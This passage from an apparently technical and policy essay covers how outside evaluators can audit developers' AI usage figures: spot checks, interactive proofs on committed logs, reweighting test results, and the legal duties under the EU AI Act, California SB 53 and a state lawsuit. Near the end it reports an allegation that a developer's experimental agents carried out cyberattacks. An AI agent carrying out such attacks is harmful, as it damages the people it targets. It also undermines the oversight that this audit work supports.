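An evaluator can open far fewer records if the developer labels the sample first. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyzes this division of work for claims about a model's average score. If g is the gap between the error that an auditor tolerates and the error that the auditor must catch, the model's owner evaluates a number of items proportional to 1/g², while the auditor evaluates a number proportional to only 1/g.

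The simplest version is a spot check. The auditor selects a large random sample, and the owner reports a result for every item in it. The auditor checks that the results average to the claimed figure, then re-evaluates a few items at random. If the true share is 20% and the owner claims 10%, the owner must give false results for about a tenth of the sample to make the average match the claim. Each re-evaluation then has a 10% chance of finding a false result, so 22 re-evaluations have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

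The table compares this with labeling the sample alone when the true share is 20%. It assumes a sample large enough that its sampling error is negligible, such as the 100,000 messages that OpenAI labels each month. The last column applies the slope rule to the running example.

| Reported share | Records if the evaluator labels alone | Records if the evaluator spot-checks | Error in the estimate (points) |
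|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 22 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 484 | 45 | 0.31 |
| 18% | 3,275 | 114 | 0.12 |

Couteau and colleagues' main protocol needs about as many evaluations as the spot check but much less communication. In one version, the owner states the total for the whole sample and for each half. The auditor picks a half at random and the owner splits it again, stating the new totals. They repeat this until one item remains, which the auditor evaluates. If the owner lies about a total, they must also lie about at least one of its halves, so the auditor's random choices may lead to a false claim about the last item.

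Their results concern a model's scores, so three things would have to change before an evaluator could apply them to usage logs:

- **The auditor needs a way to draw the records.** For real-world data, Couteau and colleagues assume that the auditor can collect fresh inputs independently, and they prove that the auditor generally needs about 1/g² of them no matter how much the owner helps. An outside evaluator can't collect any. A committed log would solve this by giving both sides a fixed, numbered list, which turns the task into the simpler problem of checking the share of ones in a string of zeros and ones.
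- **The log must be fixed in advance.** The proofs assume that the model doesn't change during the audit, and an owner who could alter it after learning the audit set falls outside them. The same would be true of a log.
- **Both sides must label records in the same way.** If their labels differ on a fraction κ of records, the method works only when g is larger than 2κ. A classifier that disagrees with human labels on 16.1% of sessions, as in one study in the section on mistakes, would leave an evaluator unable to catch errors smaller than about 32 points. The evaluator would therefore have to rerun the developer's exact classifier, which verifies the labeling but not the classifier's accuracy.

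The version that allows for disagreement also requires many more evaluations by the auditor. With the settings in the proof (a gap of 10 points and a 10% limit on each kind of error), it needs about 1,150 even if the two sides never disagree, more than ten times as many as simple sampling. It needs fewer than simple sampling only when the gap is below about one point. Proofs of this kind often use cautious constants, so the real requirement may be lower. For usage shares, a spot check on committed logs seems more practical.

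### Measuring the failure rate directly

An evaluator who can run code on the logs could use it to grade the model's real responses, so it would make little sense to collect usage shares and reweight a test set. With 100,000 graded responses and a true failure rate of 5.1%, the standard error would be 0.07 percentage points. The result wouldn't depend on covariate shift, the support condition or the joint shares, but it would still require an accurate grader and a complete log. OpenAI's replay study worked in much the same way, but the company's own staff carried it out.

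Researchers can run a smaller evaluation on donated conversations without the developer's help. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) assesses the answers ChatGPT gave to health questions in conversations from the same four-country panel. The results describe those donors rather than all users, but the method doesn't require usage statistics.

Reweighting remains useful when the evaluator is allowed to see only a small sample. Suppose the evaluator opens 110 random conversations in the running example. Grading the responses would turn up five or six failures, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The evaluator could instead label each conversation for tool use and length, then weight the failure rates from the 1,000 test prompts by the share of conversations with each combination of the two. This would reduce the standard error to 0.94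 points. Grading alone would require about 550 conversations to match that.

This works because most of the information about failures comes from the test, and the sample only has to supply the mix of conversations. The sample also shows the joint shares, but the estimate still depends on the covariate shift assumption.

Reweighting is also useful when nobody can grade real responses well. Users' questions often have no known correct answer, while test items do, and some failures take an expert hours to recognize. It also helps when an evaluator wants to keep its grading rules secret so that the developer can't train against them. Once someone has checked a table of usage shares, many evaluators can apply it to many models without anyone opening the logs again.

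### What the law requires

In the European Union, a developer can already be fined for lying to the regulator about usage. The AI Act lets the European Commission request information from providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and give a deadline. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate rule sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving such information to national authorities, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*.

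The word "incomplete" could cover selective disclosure, but the duty applies only to answers that an authority has requested, not to figures that a developer publishes voluntarily. An outside evaluator can't make such a request. The Commission could probably ask for usage statistics if it needed them to judge whether a provider was meeting its obligations, such as assessing the risks of its most capable models.

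The Commission has had its enforcement powers over these providers since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests to August 24 and says they were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to September 1 and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. Those subjects do not include usage shares.

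The EU's AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers. It could fill the largest gap in the technical checks, because an employee may know that records are missing from a log even when no outsider could tell.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is narrower. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The ban also covers statements about whether a company follows its own safety framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory,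 *California SB 53*, 2025).

That definition would not ordinarily cover a false figure for coding or long conversations. It could cover a false figure that the developer used to argue that a catastrophic risk was low, for example by understating how many requests concern dangerous pathogens or how often its agents run without supervision.

More general laws may apply more widely. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its experimental agents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, and alleges that the company misled customers and the public about its safeguards. If a court accepts that argument, a similar one might apply to false usage statistics that a developer used to sell its product. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas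 with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. The court has yet to rule on these claims, but they suggest that even a state with subpoena power may struggle to get a developer's internal records.

An evaluator without such powers can still write the duty into a contract. The developer would warrant that its figures are accurate, cover all traffic in a stated period and match a committed log. A false figure would then breach the contract, even if no AI law covered it.
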